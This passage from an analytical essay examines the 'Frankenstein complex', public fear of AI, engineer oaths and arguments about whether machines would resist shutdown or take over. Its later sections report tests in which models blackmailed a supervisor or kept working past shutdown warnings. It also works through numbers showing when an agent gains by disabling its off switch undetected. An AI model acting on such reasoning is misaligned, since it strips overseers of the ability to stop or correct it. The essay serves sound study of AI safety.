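The Westerners objected less on principle than the Japanese did, and their average of 2.55 means that they mostly disagreed with those items. This is roughly the opposite of what one would expect if there were a Western taboo. Syrdal and colleagues still saw support for Kaplan, because they gave more weight to the correlations between scales than to the averages. Negative and positive attitudes had a correlation of −0.39 among Westerners and 0.01 among the Japanese, and several other pairs of scales showed a similar gap. The researchers took this to mean that Westerners were responding to humanoid robots as such,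 rather than to particular issues. That may be so, but it doesn't show a taboo, because people who are consistently keen on robots would produce the same correlations.

The result also didn't hold up very well. For *Differences on Social Acceptance of Humanoid Robots between Japan and the UK*, Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn surveyed 100 people in each country in early 2014, half in their twenties and half in their fifties. They used one survey company for both countries because inconsistent sampling had been a problem in the earlier work. This time the British were more negative than the Japanese. The youngest Westerners had been the most skeptical group in 2013, but now Britons in their twenties had higher hopes for humanoid robots than older Britons or Japanese people their age. The negative correlation between fears and hopes appeared among Britons in their fifties (−0.40) but not among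 those in their twenties (0.15), even though the average age of the 2013 Western sample was 28. The comparison isn't exact, because the five scales had not replicated and the researchers had to build new ones.

Nomura and colleagues found no difference between the countries on the scale with the blasphemy items, and no overall correlation between any of the scales and religious commitment. They measured commitment with a single question, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that the fear is about intruding on God's domain. HRI Scale Database's *Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire (FSQ)* (2024) criticizes the 2013 paper for reporting no test of validity, but the 2014 scores correlated with an established scale of negative attitudes toward robots, so the questionnaire does measure dislike of robots in some form.

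Asimov's own version of the fear has nearly disappeared from the scoring. The closest item is "I feel that in the future, society will be dominated by humanoid robots." In 2013 it was grouped with blasphemy. In the 2014 data it was split among negative feelings, hopes and religious objections, so the researchers' rule required them to drop it.

Most of this literature doesn't mention McCauley. In her 2022 note for Robohub, Murphy calls the existence of the Frankenstein complex "a source of endless debate" and cites Kaplan and the 2013 questionnaire, but not McCauley. She also separates the complex from the uncanny valley, the creepiness of a robot that looks almost human. Robert Marks does cite McCauley's workshop paper, in Mind Matters' *AI and the Seductive Optics of the Frankenstein Complex* (2019), but only in a footnote to the statement that Asimov coined the term. Marks then conflates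 the complex with the uncanny valley. He writes that although he understands AI, his skin still crawls when he watches Sophia, a humanoid robot with a bare scalp, and he thinks a wig would help. If Marks is typical, explaining the technology to people won't calm them the way McCauley hoped it would.

Michael Szollosy, who studies robots in popular culture, gives a psychoanalytic reason why explanation might fail. In "Freud, Frankenstein and our fear of robots" (2017), he applies the idea of projection, in which people split off a part of themselves they can't accept and place it in something else, which then seems to threaten them. On his account, people fear that devotion to reason and industry is making them cold and mechanical, and they project this fear onto robots. This would explain why film robots so often look human, even though armed two-legged machines would be a very inefficient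 way to exterminate humanity. But his evidence comes from novels, films and headlines, and it is hard to think of a survey result that would refute him. Even if he is right about the source of the fear, a real machine could still be dangerous.

### Was fear the biggest hurdle?

McCauley predicted in his workshop paper that public fear would be the biggest hurdle for intelligent robots. That fear is present in 2026. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in all of them. In the Pew Research Center survey, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited and 9% more excited than concerned. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a September poll of 2,140 US adults in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly.

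Much of this fear is not the Frankenstein complex. Someone who expects to lose a job to AI isn't expecting a rebellion, and in the poll that Labow describes, about eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers. About as many wanted it to prioritize keeping AI under human control, which is closer to Asimov's theme. The fear of trespass that McCauley describes is less evident. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. If religious unease were the main cause, Republicans, the more religious party, would probably be more worried, although party loyalties could be hiding the effect.

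People use AI despite their fears. Mitchell (2026), in *Only 16% of Americans Think AI Will Help Society*, takes that figure from Pew, which also found that 49% of Americans use chatbots at least occasionally, up from 33% in 2024. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports that Gallup found a similar pattern across countries. Wealthy countries with many daily users of AI tended to be more fearful about the future, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West".

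McCauley's forecast about whether people would use intelligent machines looks wrong. He could reply that he was writing mainly about autonomous humanoid robots. A chatbot has no body, and a nervous user can close it, so these figures don't show whether the same people would let a humanoid robot look after their parents. He could also say that fear works through politics, since somebody who uses a chatbot every day may still vote to restrict the companies that make it. Both replies have some force, but neither justifies calling public fear the "biggest" obstacle. For years after 2007, the main obstacle to intelligent robots was that nobody knew how to build them, as Blank and Kuffner had more or less told him.

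### Oaths without licenses

The clearest use of McCauley's oath by someone else is in *Who Will Drive the Revolution?* (2013), a Brown University blog post by Suzannah Weiss. It opens with his line about remembering that intelligent machines "are for the benefit of humanity", and names him. Weiss uses the line to argue that it can be unethical *not* to build robots, given how many people need care or do dangerous work. Most of her post is about who funds robotics. In 2012, the 22 best-funded robotics companies raised almost $200 million in venture capital, and about $84 million of it went to medical robots. Dependence on funders is a problem for a builder's oath, because the builder often doesn't choose what to build.

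Others have since proposed oaths. Computing's *Make AI developers sign Hippocratic Oath, urges ethics report* describes a proposal from the RSA and YouGov for compulsory ethics training in graduate computer science degrees, possibly ending in a pledge. Suskind's *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* (2025) offers a "Hinton Oath", named after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Suskind, a surgeon, wrote it when she had just watched her son recite the medical oath. Its line "I will not create tools that cannot be overseen, controlled, or reversed" is much more specific than a promise to benefit humanity, and an engineer who took it seriously might have to turn down some jobs, but Suskind proposes no way to enforce the oath.

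The most elaborate version also comes from a doctor, Siafakas, who doesn't cite McCauley. In *Do we need a Hippocratic Oath for artificial intelligence scientists?* (2021), he wants students to swear, among other things, never to use AI to develop lethal weapons and to take all necessary steps against corrupt practices "even if my life is in danger". Unlike Suskind, he mentions penalties, such as losing the right to work in AI. But nobody can take that right away, because AI researchers need no license to practice. The environmental scientist Valerie Pasquarella made this point about licenses to D'Agostino (2022), in *Do scientists need an AI Hippocratic oath?*, and added that researchers may never meet the people their work affects. She nevertheless favored an oath as a way to state a community's standards. John Nosta, who sat on a Google health advisory board, told D'Agostino that an oath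 felt more like a "feel good" tactic, and pointed out that society manages fire with legislation and insurance.

Medicine doesn't rely on its oath either. A licensing board can stop a doctor from practicing whether or not the doctor took an oath, and D'Agostino notes that most medical schools no longer require graduates to recite the Hippocratic oath. Siafakas concedes that the oath did not prevent Nazi medical atrocities or the Tuskegee syphilis study, and that personal responsibility alone "is not sufficient". He would add regulators with influence over funding, and eventually an international treaty and a world court, though it isn't clear how much the oath would contribute alongside them.

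Some people will keep an oath that carries no sanctions, but they are probably the people who were already being careful. Murphy and Woods's approach has the advantage here, because product liability applies even to a manufacturer who has sworn nothing. Still, laws and standards usually come late, and Siafakas suggests that in the meantime an oath could protect scientists from employers who want to misuse their work. An engineer who refuses to release an unsafe system is in a stronger position if all her colleagues have sworn to refuse as well, although without a licensing rule the company can replace her with someone who hasn't taken the oath.

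## Would machines have a reason to take over?

Engineers who intend to refuse unsafe work need some idea of what would make a system unsafe, and McCauley thought they could rule out rebellion. His abstracts don't give the premises behind this conclusion, so the best way to test it is to examine premises that other people have used to reach it. One is that machines have nothing to resent. Another is that they have no wish to survive unless somebody gives them one. Sloman offered a third in his email, that a very intelligent machine would have better goals than mistreating people.

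Each premise removes a possible motive for takeover, but none rules out takeover as a by-product of some other job. If control is useful for that job, AI systems could gain control that humans did not intend to give and cannot take back.

### Resentment and the will to survive

The premise about resentment is well supported, and even people who worry about AI accept it. The New Atlantis' *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who calls the notion of robotic rebellion "silly". Human beings evolved in tribes, where they came to resent exploitation and low status and sometimes to overthrow the chief, but an AI has no such ancestry. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, borrows Yudkowsky's example of how people attribute human motives to nonhumans: old magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries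 off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and probably didn't consider whether a giant insect would.

The premise is weaker for machines modelled on people. Bostrom notes that a digital copy of a human brain might inherit human motives. Language models fall in between, since they have no tribal past but learned from the writing of people who have one.

Sotala and Yampolskiy report Jenkins's view that a machine will act against humans only if someone programs it to value itself over them. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes a similar argument from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. LeCun argues that evolution gave humans a desire for resources and influence to help them survive, and that engineers have no reason to build this desire into AI. He is probably right that they don't need to, but a machine that places no value on its own survival may still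 protect itself if it has to be running to do its work.

### The switch and the task

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, presented this argument at McCauley's university, the University of Memphis, in March 2008, the year after McCauley's article came out. The transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is and however the system was built. His example is a robot whose goal is to play chess. If someone turns it off, it plays no more chess, so any action that allows this scores very low by the robot's own measure. For the same reason, the robot has reason to copy itself to other machines and acquire computing resources. It also has reason to protect its goal, since a future version with a different goal would play less chess. Omohundro compares the result to "a human sociopath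 obsessed with playing chess".

Bostrom generalized this as the instrumental convergence thesis. Some things raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's goals intact, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

The step about survival is easier to check with invented numbers. Suppose an agent has to sort a warehouse's stock by tonight. If it stays on, it has a 90% chance of succeeding. There is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes, leaving the stock unsorted.

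- If the agent leaves the switch alone, its chance of finishing is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.
- If it disables the switch, its chance of finishing is 0.90.

An agent that compares its options only by the chance of finishing its task will disable its off switch, even though its calculation doesn't include fear, anger or a wish to live.

The answer is quite sensitive to the set-up, though. If tampering may alert a supervisor, who then certainly shuts the agent down, the chance of finishing after tampering is 0.9 times the chance of going undetected. This beats 0.81 only if the risk of detection is below 10%. A clumsy agent under good supervision should therefore leave the switch alone, but we can infer little from its good behavior about what a more capable agent would do. If instead a newer machine takes over after a shutdown and finishes the job 95% of the time, leaving the switch alone gives a 0.81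 + (0.1 × 0.95) = 0.905 chance that the job gets finished. This is slightly better than 0.90, so the agent has a reason to let people replace it. The designers might also penalize tampering. In the original example, any penalty greater than 0.09 of the value of a finished task is enough to protect the switch.

So the result needs several assumptions. The agent has to choose actions by their expected effect on its goal, and the goal has to depend on what happens after the shutdown. The agent must know about the switch and have a fairly safe way to interfere with it that takes few resources. Nobody else can be about to finish the job equally well, and nothing else the agent values can outweigh the gain from interfering. Omohundro allowed for this last condition in Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), where he describes the drives as tendencies that a system will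 act on "unless something explicitly contradicts them".

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) disputes the assumption that the agent knows about its off switch. It argues that an optimization algorithm has no use or meaning outside the search space its makers defined. This seems right about an ordinary chess program, because it searches over chess moves, which don't include pulling out a plug. Omohundro's robot must have a much broader model of the world than it needs for chess. But the objection doesn't apply well to a software agent that reads files and runs commands, because a shutdown script is a file it could read.

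A machine might disable its off switch without having a reason to take over. Bostrom argues that a superintelligent agent whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats to itself. A modest goal might not prevent this. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could keep checking its count, and although each check would be worth less than the last, it would have no reason to stop if checking had no downside. Bostrom adds that expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that can't gather and use resources very easily, or for those facing rivals of similar power. The takeover argument therefore applies mainly to extremely capable agents with little opposition, unlike the argument about the switch, which applies to fairly ordinary ones.

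The engineers in Asimov's stories deliberately gave robots self-preservation as the Third Law and ranked it last, so a robot shuts down when ordered to. Instrumental self-preservation, by contrast, has no fixed rank. Its strength depends on the task, and it disappears if the agent's destruction would serve the goal better. Deleting the Third Law would not remove instrumental self-preservation. A robot with only the Second Law, sent to fetch coffee, would still have a reason to keep running until it had delivered the coffee. An order to stop would override that reason, but the robot might satisfy the Second Law to the letter by making sure it never received the order.

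LeCun uses the coffee example too. He says engineers would have to be extremely talented to build a robot that destroyed everything in its path to the coffee, and extremely stupid to leave out the obvious safeguards. Yampolskiy replies that LeCun is dismissing research indicating that such drives arise for economic and game-theoretic reasons. This reply addresses LeCun's claim that the drives won't appear by themselves, but not his claim that competent people would add something to counteract them. Whether they would succeed is an engineering question, and the tests described below are more relevant to it than the theory.

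### Sloman's better goals

Sloman told McCauley that the more intelligent machines are, the less likely they are to behave dreadfully. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence would not necessarily make machines behave better.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The thesis is hard to dispute on that definition, because skill at finding means does not determine a planner's ends. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be a brilliant planner. Bostrom adds that the thesis could hold even if some moral truths move anyone who fully understands them, since a machine might plan superbly but lack whatever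 faculty that understanding requires.

Sloman may have counted choosing one's goals well as part of being "intelligent". If so, he and Bostrom don't contradict each other, and the disagreement is over which kind of machine people will build. Sloman also made a claim about likelihood, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about possibility. Bostrom says in a note that the thesis doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence an arbitrary goal would be easy in practice. Yampolskiy cites it as a direct demonstration that superintelligence doesn't imply benevolence. He is right that it doesn't, but superintelligence and benevolence could still tend to go together.

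Sloman's bigger problem is that his list of bad motives is too short. A machine with none of the motives on it, such as greed or sadism, would still compare 0.90 with 0.81. Greater intelligence may make matters worse because, as Bostrom points out, a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognize the instrumental reasons it has.

Sloman's other reassurance was that machines could hardly treat people worse than people treat each other. Yampolskiy answers a similar argument by saying that people often have the resources to defeat a human adversary but might not have enough to defeat a more capable one.

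### The "no motive" view in machine ethics

Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss views of this kind in section 3.1.2 of their survey, "Little risk, no action needed". They don't name McCauley there, although they later cite him as a critic of the Three Laws. Their examples include Bryson, who thought AI would be no more dangerous than other technologies, and Whitby, who argued that AI systems would have no particular motivation to act against us. Whitby also observed that the most intelligent people have not consistently acquired the most authority.

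Sotala and Yampolskiy call the idea that machines lack a motive "intuitively appealing", but think Omohundro and Bostrom have made strong theoretical arguments against it. They allow that the right design might partly work around the drives. They answer the historical point by noting that an AI could copy itself, coordinate closely with its copies, or think faster than any person, none of which clever humans have been able to do. This answer is reasonable, but in 2015 it was entirely theoretical.

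Earlier in the survey, they describe how people could lose control even if machines had no motive to take over. People hand over more and more decisions because machines make them better or more cheaply, and eventually the machines become too difficult to replace. McCauley's argument against rebellion doesn't rule this out, and neither would a proof that instrumental convergence is false.

Machine ethicists often doubted the premise about capability instead. In *The Future of Moral Machines*, written after his book with Wallach, Allen said he was skeptical about the Singularity, the predicted moment when machines suddenly surpass human intelligence, and thought "friendly A.I." would take considerable scientific progress. In a discussion with readers, he called AI enthusiasts overly optimistic about what general intelligence would require. He also said he would need a much more detailed case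 about the risks before he gave up on building machines with limited moral judgment. These doubts are mostly about how soon the problem would arise, and they are weaker now that AI agents do long stretches of skilled work.

Allen also mentions colleagues who treated moral machines as a kind of joke because they thought machines do only what people tell them to. In their view, a robot would rob a bar only if someone had instructed or built it to. Omohundro's example of the chess robot is a fair reply, since its only instruction was to win at chess.

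### Tests on language models

By 2025 researchers could test how AI systems responded to the prospect of being shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes one such experiment, which caused a stir when Anthropic published the system card for its Claude 4 model. The model had access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The experiment shows that a model can behave this way, but it provides little evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the emails supplied both the threat of shutdown and the means of countering it.

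Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran a larger test, which Thorstad considers the most comprehensive so far. They asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of math problems and to run a command to get each new one. Partway through, each model received a warning that using the command again would start a script to deactivate it. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

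Much as in the warehouse example, these models had a task and no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Telling the models to comply even if this interfered with the task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%. With an instruction that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction", Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time.

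DeepMind's interpretability team followed this up by testing three leading models. The models stopped resisting when the team explained that they could let the shutdown happen by continuing to request the next task. They also stopped when the team gave a reason for the shutdown, that a more capable system was going to replace the model. The version of the example with a replacement would predict this second result, though perhaps any sensible reason would have made the request clearer.

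Other researchers measure resistance in models' replies. *Mass Producing Training Data* counts a fine-tuned model as resisting if its replies include pleas, bargaining, requests for a backup or attempts to enlist the user's help.

The grading rules in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) do not count sentimentality or talk of AI consciousness as resistance, but they do count a real attempt to delay the shutdown, even a polite one. This kind of test could catch a model that imitates fictional robots but miss one that accepts shutdown graciously in conversation and then works around it during a task.

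### The skeptical case in 2026

Thorstad grants that some AI systems resist shutdown in some situations, and that future ones probably will too. But he denies that this does much to show that catastrophe is likely. He argues that an agent may have many goals, including respecting what people want. Self-preservation may help with one goal and conflict with the rest, so nobody can predict whether an agent will resist shutdown without knowing its goals and how much each one matters to it.

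His other main point is that the argument for catastrophic risk works only if agents would resist shutdown in the particular situations where their actions would lead to catastrophe. A catastrophe would itself wreck many goals, so one has to assume either that the agent places no final value on human welfare and preferences, or that its other goals often outweigh a catastrophe. Neither assumption follows from the general claim that survival is useful.

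Thorstad interprets the shutdown tests similarly. Schlatter and colleagues studied one task, in which no significant harm was at stake. Once the models had clear instructions, most of the remaining resistance to shutdown came from Grok 4, and Thorstad thinks the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

He also examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses its shutdown button will reliably try to prevent the pressing. One assumption is that the agent cares only about outcomes and is indifferent to whether it has tampered with the button. The warehouse agent was like this until its designers added a penalty. Thorstad's counterexample to the general picture is his dog, who picks up something unmentionable on a walk and drops it when asked. The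 dog would rather eat it, other things being equal, but his preference changes once there is a request. (A dog that sees the request coming may of course swallow faster, and Thorstad's own definition of the problem requires that agents not try to prevent requests.)

This is a much better defense of McCauley's conclusion than the claim that machines have nothing to resent, because it allows that a machine can have a reason to keep running and addresses how often that reason would outweigh its other reasons. It still has gaps. An agent that cares about human welfare might not realize that its actions are leading to catastrophe, and then its concern for people gives it no special reason to stop. Clear instructions worked well in the tests, but someone has to think to give them beforehand. Thorstad shows that the arguments for danger need more support, but that doesn't mean shutdown will be easy.

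He presses the point because developers need to know how common resistance to shutdown is before they can judge whether preventing it is worthwhile. The technical methods for making agents accept shutdown reduce their performance, a loss he calls a "safety tax".
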